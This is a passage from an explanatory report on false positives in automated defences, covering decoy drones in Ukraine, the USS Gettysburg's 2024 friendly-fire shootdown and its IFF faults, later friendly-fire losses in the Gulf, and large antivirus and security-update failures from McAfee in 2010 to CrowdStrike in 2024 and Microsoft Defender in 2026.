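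The decoys' effect on Iraq's radars is better documented than the claim that they used up its missiles. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, says that Iraqi batteries fired salvos at the decoys and quickly ran out of missiles. The museum credits the decoys with significantly reducing coalition aircraft losses, but their separate contribution is hard to measure because stealth aircraft and cruise missiles attacked the same defences on the same night.

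### Decoys in the war in Ukraine

Russia has sent decoys on a far larger scale. Its main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that it now builds itself. Russia sends Shaheds together with cheaper drones, the Gerbera and Parodiya, which Ukrainian crews may mistake for Shaheds. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) concludes that the critical effect of Russia's tactics is to make Ukraine exhaust costly air-defence resources.

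Estimates of the decoys' share range from 38% to around half. Re: Russia (2025), an analysis project, put it at around half in July 2025. A Ukrainian air force spokesman put it at 40% that October (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, classifies 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched in December 2025 as attack drones, which leaves 40% as decoys. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German policy institute, gives 38% for the same month.

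Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the share of decoys in large attacks in 2026 at 35–40%. It prices a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000, although UNITED24 Media's *What exactly did Russia achieve by striking Ukraine's infrastructure* cites a lower estimate of about $35,000 for the Shahed. If Russia launches 60 Shaheds at $50,000 each and 40 Gerberas at $2,500 each, the decoys add about 3% to the cost of the attack but increase the number of targets by two-thirds. A defence that cannot tell them apart needs five interceptions for every three attack drones it stops.

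Decoys also make the defence's results hard to interpret, because official interception rates often include them. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports that Ukraine stopped 81% of the drones in December 2025 and missed 987. The rate for attack drones alone could be anywhere from 68%, if all 987 were among Anokhin's 3,065 attack drones, to 100%, if all 987 were decoys.

Even when Russia launched around 400 drones a night, on four nights in February 2026, Ukraine stopped at least 89% of them each time, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Interceptor drones made about a third of the interceptions at that time. They are much cheaper than missiles, so Russia gains less when Ukraine uses one against a decoy.

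By late 2026, Russia relied more on speed. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that it launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 propeller-driven ones in October. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 drones in November, about 44% of them jet-powered. *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (h.ua, 2026) reports that jet-powered Shaheds made up 1,126 of roughly 1,960 drones in the week of 22–28 November. Decoys therefore made up no more than 43% of the drones that week.

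Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered drones in one week and stopped 91% of the others, including decoys (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The jets can reach 600 kilometres an hour, which presumably makes them easy to distinguish from propeller-driven decoys. Russia seems willing to give up the disguise of looking like a decoy for a drone that is harder to hit.

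Some decoys have also become weapons, so a crew that recognises a Gerbera can no longer assume it is harmless. Rushton reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has described an enlarged Gerbera with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. The air force spokesman had already warned in 2025 that decoys could carry explosives.

### When to fire at a possible decoy

Suppose an attack drone would do $500,000 of damage and an interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping it. Shooting at a known attack drone prevents $400,000 of damage on average. If 40% of the drones are harmless decoys and the crew cannot tell which, a shot prevents $240,000 on average. If the crew has plenty of interceptors, it should therefore use any that cost less than $240,000.

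In this example, decoys change the decision only for interceptors that cost between $240,000 and $400,000. A $5,000 interceptor drone is worth using against every target, while a $3 million missile is not worth using even against a target known to be an attack drone. Decoys still raise the defence's costs, because it uses more of the cheap interceptors, but this is no reason to stop firing. If some decoys carry warheads, the case for firing is stronger.

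Attackers could make firing no longer worthwhile by sending more than M ÷ F decoys for each real weapon. With the $5,000 interceptor, F is $5,000 and M is $395,000, so they would need more than 79 decoys for each attack drone. Russia has been sending about two decoys for every three attack drones. But if interceptors were so scarce that the crew should fire only above a 30% chance of a threat, three decoys for each attack drone would be enough.

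Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, reports an acute shortage of Patriot interceptors, which are among Ukraine's most capable missiles, and says that Ukraine stopped only 28% of ballistic missiles in July 2026. A battery that fires a Patriot at a drone, real or not, may not have that interceptor when a ballistic missile arrives.

An attacker can also benefit when defenders learn to ignore alarms. Before the 1982 invasion of Lebanon, Israel held repeated exercises near the border. Clary says that Syrian and Palestinian forces reacted to the first five but not to the later ones, and that Israel invaded on the ninth. A cautious observer would still have seen a risk. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, adds one imagined occurrence and one imagined non-occurrence to the record. After eight exercises without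 an invasion, it gives a 1 in 10 chance of invasion on the ninth. Preparing would still have been worthwhile if the burden was less than about a ninth of the harm from being surprised.

Gross warns that launches like the one in March 2018 may also make Israelis less likely to take later sirens seriously. The army could consider ten wasted interceptors a small expense, but that expense doesn't include the danger to a resident who stays in bed during the next real attack.

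Crews can sometimes avoid the choice by waiting for more evidence. When a slow drone is still far from its target, they may have time to identify it with a camera or have a pilot look at it, whereas Iron Dome's crew had five seconds. Waiting matters most when the object might be a crewed aircraft. Capping the number of shots fired before someone checks the target could limit the damage when a single cause sets off many false alarms, but during a real salvo the cap would let some weapons through.

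## The Red Sea in 2024 and the Gulf in 2026

Machine-gun bullets and decoys can set off a defence because they look like weapons. Friendly aircraft can also be fired on when the signals identifying them do not reach the people deciding whether to shoot. This happened on 22 December 2024, when the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two US Navy jets. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected in time, and another narrowly missed the second jet. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. Much less is public about two incidents in the 2026 war with Iran, in which the United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait and an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz.

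### The night of 22 December 2024

The *Gettysburg* was escorting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, whose strike group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships. The cruiser ran the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, according to the investigation as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had earlier cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. A strike-group official told investigators there was never time to find out what didn't work and try something else, according to Marine Corps Times.

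On the evening of 21 December, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The *Gettysburg* had taken no part in planning the raid. Members of the watch in its combat information center, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat, did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, went down for about three hours after the launch.

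The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the carrier strike group. The reassignment surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called superiors to express concern. A US official said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, with reports of more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

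As the jets came back to land, a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information center. One of the cruiser's helicopters was also landing, so the crew reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, the SPY-1, until shortly before the shots. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar plane flying overhead, had a radar fault. The cruiser's IFF (identification friend or foe) system was also malfunctioning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch didn't know.

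### How the jets came to look alike

The investigation describes several intermittent IFF faults. The ship's displays sometimes showed out-of-date replies or left out replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode. At other times the system failed to match replies with tracks in the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft. Multiple crew members told investigators that such problems were frequent, but the failures were not properly reported up the chain of command.

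| Evidence that a jet was friendly | What went wrong | Which jets this could affect |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | The ship showed old replies, left some out or failed to match them to tracks | All |
| Position report over Link 16 | The network was degraded and kept dropping out | All |
| Continuous radar track | The crew reduced SPY-1 coverage for the helicopter | Any in the uncovered area |
| The Hawkeye's radar picture | The Hawkeye's radar had a fault | Any it would have tracked |
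| Flight schedule | The watch did not understand the plan for the jets' return | All |

This was mainly a shared outage, a common cause that removes evidence from many targets at once. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 sent no reply because of a fault in the aircraft, so another jet on the same path would probably have replied. On the *Gettysburg*, the problem was at the receiving end, so one jet after another could send a perfect reply and still appear on the screen as "unknown".

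Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, thinks much of the trouble came from one computer program. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published before the investigation came out, he writes that faults in the ship's "command and decision" software held up Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and messages from the electronic-warfare operators. One of those operators had recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck.

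Eyer relied on unnamed contacts, so the details are less certain than the Navy's findings. But the investigation does list IFF and Link 16 position reports among the ship's deficient systems. Business Insider, which reviewed the report before its release, reported that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main interoperability system early in the deployment. The degradation affected identification, track reporting and weapons coordination.

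If Eyer is right, three apparently separate ways of recognising a friend depended on one piece of software. Suppose each fails to identify a friendly jet 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail for the same jet once in 8,000 times. But if one percentage point of each 5% comes from a software fault that blocks all three, they fail together about once in 100 times. Because the fault, while present, affects every jet, the chance that the ship can identify neither of two returning jets is also about one in 100, compared with one in 64 million if all the failures were independent.

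The real fault was only partial. Eyer says some Mode 5 replies did arrive, and at least one operator received a correct reply from the jet before the *Gettysburg* shot it down. The crew then reduced the radar's coverage for the helicopter and lost the track. When the radar picked up the jet again, someone labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming anti-ship missile. This resembles the Office of Technology Assessment's example of an aircraft that disappears behind a mountain and is no longer identified when it reappears.

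### From "unknown" to "missile"

The outage explains why the jets appeared as unknown, but not why the crew decided they were missiles. Part of the reason was what the group had just been through, as with the gunners in Sicily in 1943. Marine Corps Times also reports that observers on the *Gettysburg* believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. This one false belief implied that nothing still flying towards the carrier was one of its own jets, so it could have made any number of unknown contacts look like threats, even if all the equipment had worked.

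The watch also misread the missing IFF replies because it thought the system was working. Suppose that before the ship sends a challenge, the odds that a contact is a missile are 1 to 20, or about 5%. A missile never replies. A friendly jet fails to reply 2% of the time if the ship's IFF works, and appears silent every time if it doesn't. Let w be the probability that the IFF is broken. The probability that a friendly jet appears silent is then:

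P(silent | friendly) = w + 0.02(1 − w)

Dividing the original odds by this number gives the odds that a silent contact is a missile.

| Chance that the ship's IFF is broken (w) | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 5% |

A crew that trusts its IFF completely will put the probability that a silent contact is a missile at 71%. If the crew knows the IFF is broken, silence is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 5%. If there is one chance in ten that the IFF is broken, the probability is 30%. The earlier complaints on the *Gettysburg* would have justified at least that much doubt, but only in someone who had heard about them.

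A second silent contact should then add little evidence of an attack. Suppose that two contacts are either both missiles or both friendly. A crew that is sure its IFF works will expect two friendly jets to both be silent only once in 2,500 times, so it will take the pair as overwhelming evidence of an attack. But if there is a one in ten chance that the IFF is broken, two friendly jets would both appear silent about once in ten times. Silence from both contacts would then multiply the odds of an attack by about 10, barely more than the 8.5 for a single contact.

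### Two missiles and five minutes

The *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC on 21 December, early on the 22nd local time. The first crew was returning from refuelling other aircraft. They saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. Both crew members ejected just before it hit.

The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot lit the afterburners, and both crew members considered ejecting but waited a moment longer. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. The Washington Times says the missile "deactivated before impact", which might suggest that someone on the ship stopped it. But according to Marine Corps Times, the investigation found that the crew felt the jet shake as the missile passed, then saw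 it explode in the water.

The reports of a third aircraft are well supported. Marine Corps Times and Business Insider both write, based on the investigation, that the *Gettysburg* targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* says only that the ship "tracked" it. A warship tracks everything it can see, including friendly aircraft, whereas targeting suggests that the crew was preparing to shoot. None of the three accounts explains how close the ship came to firing.

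U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions the lost jet and the near miss but not the third aircraft. U.S. Central Command's first statement, in 2024, mentioned only the lost jet. Anyone counting false positives from official announcements would have counted one for the first year, although the ship had fired on two aircraft and perhaps prepared to fire on a third. Other ships may have had unannounced near misses.

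People on the carrier realised the mistake quickly. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed that a supposed missile also had "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral and had the authority to stop the shooting, gave no order to cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, so others evidently tried to stop the shooting before the captain gave an order.

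An order after two minutes would have come too late for either jet, because the cruiser fired at both within about a minute. To prevent the second shot, somebody would have had to recognise the first mistake and get a message to the cruiser in well under a minute. The investigators thought that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. For the rest of the five minutes, only the restraint of the *Gettysburg*'s own crew protected the third aircraft and any others in the air.

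The strike group worked by what the Navy calls command by negation. The *Gettysburg*'s captain could fire without asking, and the admiral or the battle watch captain could overrule the decision. In this way it resembled a weapon in automatic mode. It had the same weakness and the same justification, which was that a cruise missile might arrive while the captain waited for permission.

### The judgement on the captain

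The investigators placed the main responsibility on the captain, who decided to fire. They concluded that firing was wrong given the "totality of information available", and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes them as calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also said that action at multiple levels could have prevented it.

This judgement is harsher than the probabilities for a silent contact alone would justify. If losing a ship is a hundred times worse than losing a jet, as in the earlier carrier example, even a 5% chance that a contact is a missile justifies firing. Eyer says that ships under attack that night had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". A captain who had to decide at once, knowing only that a silent contact was heading for the carrier, could have defended the shot.

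But the captain had more information than that. According to The Washington Times, the report lists "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. Task & Purpose quotes the report's finding that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. Eyer adds that someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, though not forcefully enough to be noticed. Any of this could have reduced the chance of a missile from 5% to far below 1%.

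But the captain may not have known all of it. Investigators judged the decision against the information available, and also found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and a team that was unable to help. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had limited the options. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the report, accepted part of the blame for failing to assess the group's total risk.

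Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense. That criticism is fair for those who knew about the IFF trouble, but less fair for the new watch, who could hardly allow for a fault that nobody had told them about. An on-screen warning that IFF replies might be missing would have helped them more than a general instruction to be sceptical.

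The Navy's press release attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor group cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members did not press their objections hard enough. It does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist says no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the faults in the IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. The passages TWZ quotes from the investigation leave little doubt that equipment played a part.

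The investigation spread the responsibility fairly widely, though Eyer may be right that the Navy tends to blame a single captain to avoid awkward questions about everything else. Several people in Eyer's account could have prevented the shooting, which is hard to reconcile with Eyer's claim that it was "inevitable" once the software faults had coincided. The captain left the ship in January 2025, in what Eyer and The Washington Times both describe as a normal change of command. The Navy has not said what discipline anyone received.

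### The same fault on other ships

A Navy officer told reporters that the *Gettysburg*'s IFF problem, a fault in how IFF worked with other systems, was "not just a cruiser issue" but "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had fought in the region, and the Navy had found software problems in Aegis, the combat system these ships use to track and engage targets. The officer did not say which ships had the IFF fault.

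A second Aegis ship with the same fault might therefore have also shown the jets as unknown, so its agreement with the *Gettysburg* would have been weak evidence that the classification was right. Eyer says that the Navy's engineers routinely deliver programs with known faults without telling the crews, because they consider most of the faults trivial. He also says that the engineers had known about the stuck electronic-warfare messages since 2021. If so, each crew had to discover a problem that the engineers could have told all of them about.

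Still, the fault seldom led to a shot. Marine Corps Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023, but coverage of the investigation describes only one American warship, the *Gettysburg*, as having shot down a friendly jet during that fighting. The fault was therefore dangerous mainly when combined with other failures, such as a watch crew that did not know about it or a jet that the radar had lost and found again. These failures are more likely to happen together in a heavy attack, when crews are tired and aircraft return at unplanned times.

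Business Insider reports that a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in February 2024, but a malfunction in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching the drone.

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting Aegis deficiencies, not only those involving IFF. That is slightly less than the price of the lost jet, which Business Insider puts at roughly $60 million. The Navy officer described the repairs as still under way. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. New software can introduce new faults on every ship that receives it. Training takes effect more slowly, but it could also help crews deal with faults that nobody has found yet.

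### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in the early days of its war with Iran. This is the largest of the recent friendly-fire losses, but the evidence about its cause is much weaker than for the *Gettysburg*. The United States originally said that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake. Nine months later, an Associated Press report still attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

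Press reports after the incident said a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired on the jets. The two versions may not conflict, because a country's fighters are part of its air defences, but they point to different kinds of error. If a ground-based missile battery fired, the cause could lie in its radar, IFF or software criteria, and other batteries might share it. If one pilot fired at all three jets, the pilot may have identified the group once and applied that label to every jet. The three losses would then come from one mistake, as can happen with formation assessment.

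Neither version is evidence that an automated system made the decision. If a fighter pilot fired, automation is a less likely explanation, though a ground controller or a computer could still have given the pilot a false track. To find out, investigators would need to know whether the shooter challenged the jets by IFF, what reply came back and who labelled them hostile.

Iranian pilots have made their own claims about the losses, but the sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* describe the incident as Kuwaiti friendly fire. The sources say one of the pilots who ejected over Kuwait was shot down again about a month later, by a surface-to-air missile over Iran. CBS News does not name them, and they may be repeating the official account, so they are not strong independent confirmation. But blaming an ally for three lost jets embarrasses both governments,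 so they are unlikely to have invented the story. Kuwaiti fire remains the best-supported explanation.

### The F-16 of 4 December 2026

On Friday 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, by the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had just launched several drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later, Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). A full investigation is under way.

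An American official, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the F-16 before it crashed. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* says that friendly fire shot it down, but Slayton writes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. The pilot may have ejected because a missile was about to strike, as the first crew did over the Red Sea, or may have lost control while trying to avoid one. Before Central Command acknowledged its part, Iranian officials had said that another American aircraft hit the F-16. They seem to have been right at least about who fired, so Iranian claims about the F-15Es are also worth checking against the evidence.

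On the same day as Central Command's statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for any engagement of American or allied forces by their own side. The new term is less precise in ordinary use. The *Gettysburg* reportedly targeted three friendly jets, fired at two and hit one, and "incorrect targeting" could describe what happened to all three. Anyone who compiles friendly-fire statistics from future announcements will need to check whether a weapon was fired and whether it hit.

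Central Command's statement did not identify the aircraft that targeted the F-16 or explain how the mistake arose. Drones and missiles were in the air beforehand, as in the Red Sea, and a crew that has just faced real threats may be more likely to see another, but this is an inference from earlier cases. Nothing released by 6 December points to automatic classification, an IFF fault or a common cause that endangered other aircraft.

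## Antivirus false positives that disabled many computers at once

Few air-defence incidents involve more than three aircraft, so they provide little direct evidence of what happens when one error affects thousands of targets. Antivirus software has made errors on that scale several times. Like a weapon in automatic mode, it often acts without human approval, but it usually has no operator watching who could stop it. It also applies the same rules on millions of computers.

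Many of an antivirus program's rules are *signatures*, patterns of bytes that the vendor has found in malicious software. When a file contains one of these patterns, the program deletes the file or *quarantines* it by moving it to a place where it cannot run. Computers are exposed to the newest viruses until signatures for them arrive, so vendors typically release new signatures several times a day, which leaves little time for testing.

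### McAfee, 21 April 2010

McAfee released update 5958 for its antivirus program at 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, according to Krebs on Security (2010). It included a new signature for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files. The signature also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate file that Windows needs to run many basic services. When McAfee's program blocked or quarantined that file, the computer lost its network connection, restarted repeatedly, or both.

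US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government notice, says the error occurred on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, then a common version. There were scattered reports of trouble on other versions too.

Many organisations used a McAfee program called ePolicyOrchestrator to update all their computers from one place. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, collected reports that day for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors problems on the internet. He wrote that central management seemed to have spread the bad signature faster but could not undo it, because the affected computers were no longer on the network.

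One administrator repaired some machines remotely with a startup script, which worked only if svchost.exe was still in place. The University of Illinois (2010) told its staff that many machines would update and repair themselves. For the rest, a technician had to start each computer in a restricted mode, copy a patch onto it and restore svchost.exe if it was missing.

McAfee also had trouble withdrawing the update. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010) describes a briefing at which a McAfee engineer explained that the company copied its updates to many servers and had no central one to switch off. Just under five hours after the release, McAfee announced that it had removed the file from its download servers for corporate customers. Many offices on the US West Coast probably escaped the problem because their working day had not begun when the update was released.

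### The damage and the testing failure

McAfee said the update had affected less than half of one percent of its business customers and a smaller share of consumers, but it never said how many computers that was. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports guesses as high as 300,000. That is exactly 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee said it protected, so someone may have multiplied those two figures to get it. The result would be unreliable if McAfee's percentage referred to companies rather than computers, since one company could have thousands of computers. One school district, quoted by The Register (2010), said the update had affected more than 5,000 of its machines.

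About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency-room patients without traumas, according to Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk*. Technicians in Kentucky told state police to shut down the computers in their patrol cars.

The head of a computer-forensics company estimated that each repair would take about 30 minutes by hand. At that rate, repairing 300,000 computers would take 150,000 hours, or a year's work for about 75 people. If all 5,000 of the school district's machines needed manual repair, ten technicians would need more than six weeks.

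McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing system, according to AFP's *McAfee* (2010). 404 Tech Support reports that an engineer with about 15 years at the company had altered the test environment to match the computers of a government defence customer, and nobody restored the standard set-up. The altered environment hid the problem with Windows XP Service Pack 3.

McAfee had made similar mistakes before. eWeek's *McAfee Scrambles to Contain Virus Definition Gaffe* describes an earlier update that flagged hundreds of legitimate programs as an old virus and quarantined or deleted several widely used ones, including Microsoft Excel. IEEE Spectrum reports that McAfee seemed to promise better testing after another false positive in 2008.

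After the 2010 failure, McAfee planned to test each update in three separate places and to keep a list of essential system files that its software should never remove. It also suggested that customers delay updates so that others would discover any fault first. 404 Tech Support asked, "What happens if everybody delays?" Waiting a few hours protects a company only if others install the update sooner, and it leaves the company more exposed to new viruses in the meantime. John Pescatore, an analyst quoted in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* (Prince, 2010), still thought a few hours' delay was prudent. A better option for large organisations is to test each update on a small group of their own computers first. One administrator who already did this told Bruneau it had "served us well".

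### False positives that outsiders can cause

McAfee's error was an accident, but outsiders have also caused false positives deliberately. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's automated systems issued signatures that misclassified three harmless programs as malware, including the installer for a Brother printer. Jia and Batchelder report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the signatures within eight hours and then found that somebody had attacked its automated systems the day before.

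In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) warned other vendors that Microsoft was receiving thousands of specially made files and suspicious reports every month. Some attackers were exploiting how vendors share samples of suspected malware. If several vendors learn from the same false sample, their products can make the same mistake, just as AI models trained on the same dataset can share its gaps.

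Legitimate data can also match a signature if it contains a harmless fragment of a virus. In *Stoned Bitcoin*, Stevens (2014) traced false alarms about Bitcoin files to two transactions containing byte sequences from an old virus. Every computer with a full copy of Bitcoin's transaction record stores those bytes, so antivirus programs could raise the false alarm on all of these computers.

Researchers at SafeBreach, a security firm, reported a more serious weakness that let an outsider plant data to make security products delete legitimate files, including entire databases. According to the summary of their talk, *EDR = Erase Data Remotely, By Cooking An Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* (2023), three well-known products were vulnerable in their default settings. The summary also notes that people usually regard signatures as the most reliable kind of detection, with the fewest false positives.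 That reputation is based on ordinary files and may not hold for files that an adversary has altered.

Microsoft released a fix for its antivirus program, Defender, in April 2023, according to Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss*. SafeBreach found that Defender was still vulnerable, and Microsoft issued another fix in December. When SafeBreach warned it a third time, Microsoft replied that its existing measures had reduced the risk enough. Kaspersky, whose product had the same weakness, did not release a fix at first but later did, though SafeBreach would not guarantee that it would prevent further attacks.

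Whether Microsoft was right to stop there depends partly on how easily an attacker could plant the data. According to Techzine, the attacker must first have access to the files or databases, which would make the risk lower. According to the summary of the 2023 talk, an attacker could plant the data over the internet without logging in. Both could be true if Microsoft's fixes blocked the easier methods.

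Using both vendors' products would not have solved the problem. Each deletes files independently, so the second product cannot prevent a wrong deletion by the first and may wrongly delete other files. Requiring both to flag a file before either deletes it would help little if the same planted data could trigger both.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled far more computers than McAfee's did, although it did not misclassify anything. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for suspicious behaviour on a computer, and the company regularly sends it new detection rules. One rule released on 19 July 2024 needed to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that Falcon read past the end of the list of 20 when it looked for the twenty-first, which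 crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million computers in that time, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 computers a minute.

The mismatch had been in the software since February. CrowdStrike's tests did not detect it because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to look it up. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked for the same reason. A separate program that checked new rules was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 items would be available. The earlier successful updates were therefore no evidence that the software could handle a rule that used the 21st item.

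Like McAfee's signature, the bad rule was sent out as a detection update, separately from new versions of the software. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not apply these precautions to detection rules because it needed to respond quickly to new threats. A customer who had chosen an older version could still receive the faulty rule within minutes, if that version contained the mismatch. CrowdStrike has since started releasing rules in stages too, and says that this will also limit sudden increases in false positives.

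After the CrowdStrike outage, as in 2010, technicians had to repair the computers by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruptions at 759 of them (34%). At least 239 of the failed services had a direct role in patient care, such as giving staff access to health records or monitoring fetuses. Most services recovered within six hours, but some were down for more than two days.

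The researchers could see from outside that a service had stopped responding, but they couldn't tell whether staff had another way to do the work. One of their two methods found 128 outages on the day of the update, compared with an average of 6 a day in the preceding two weeks, so failures unrelated to the update probably explain only about 5% of the 128.

### Errors in 2025 and 2026

More recent errors have involved logins, web traffic and the certificates that computers use to recognise each other. In April 2025, Microsoft's login service for organisations, Entra ID, locked many people out of their accounts because of false alerts that their passwords had leaked. Administrators suspected a mistake because the affected accounts had unique passwords, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*.

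Many of them blamed a new Microsoft tool for detecting leaked passwords. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) says that the tool had just appeared in its own system and that Microsoft seemed to have "flipped a switch". According to SOCRadar's summary, Microsoft said it had mistakenly recorded some of the temporary tokens that keep people signed in. When it cancelled those tokens as a precaution, its systems treated the accounts as compromised and locked them. Both explanations could be true if the new tool turned the cancellations into alerts.

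On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, affected a machine-learning model. The model scores how likely each website visit is to come from a person instead of an automated program, or bot. It reads its list of features from a file that Cloudflare updates across its network every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database change added duplicate entries to this file, which pushed it past the software's limit of 200 features.

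This affected two versions of Cloudflare's software differently. The newer version crashed, so visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every visit a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Websites that used these scores to block bots would therefore have turned away large numbers of real people. The scores were meaningless because the model had no usable list of features, not because it had learned anything wrong.

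Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions of the file alternated, and the company's status page happened to go down at the same time. They restored most traffic in about three hours. Cloudflare later built a system that releases such files gradually and withdraws them automatically if problems appear.

On 30 April 2026, a Microsoft Defender update wrongly classified two *root certificates* as malware. Computers use root certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine. These two came from DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, and were on virtually every Windows computer, according to Notebookcheck. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that Defender removed them from some machines. Without them, a computer may distrust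 legitimate websites and programs.

The error followed a real security breach in which attackers obtained DigiCert certificates for signing software. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates in response, and Microsoft, trying to protect its customers quickly, wrote a rule that was too broad. Some organisations took Defender's alerts as proof of an infection and completely rebuilt their computers. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, says on DigiCert's behalf that a corrected update should have restored the certificates automatically. Much of the rebuilding was therefore probably unnecessary.

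At the start of September 2026, Microsoft's Safe Links, which checks links for threats, began blocking ordinary Google links as malware, according to WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026). Google links are so common that a rule that misclassifies them will affect many people, even if it classifies almost every other address correctly.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

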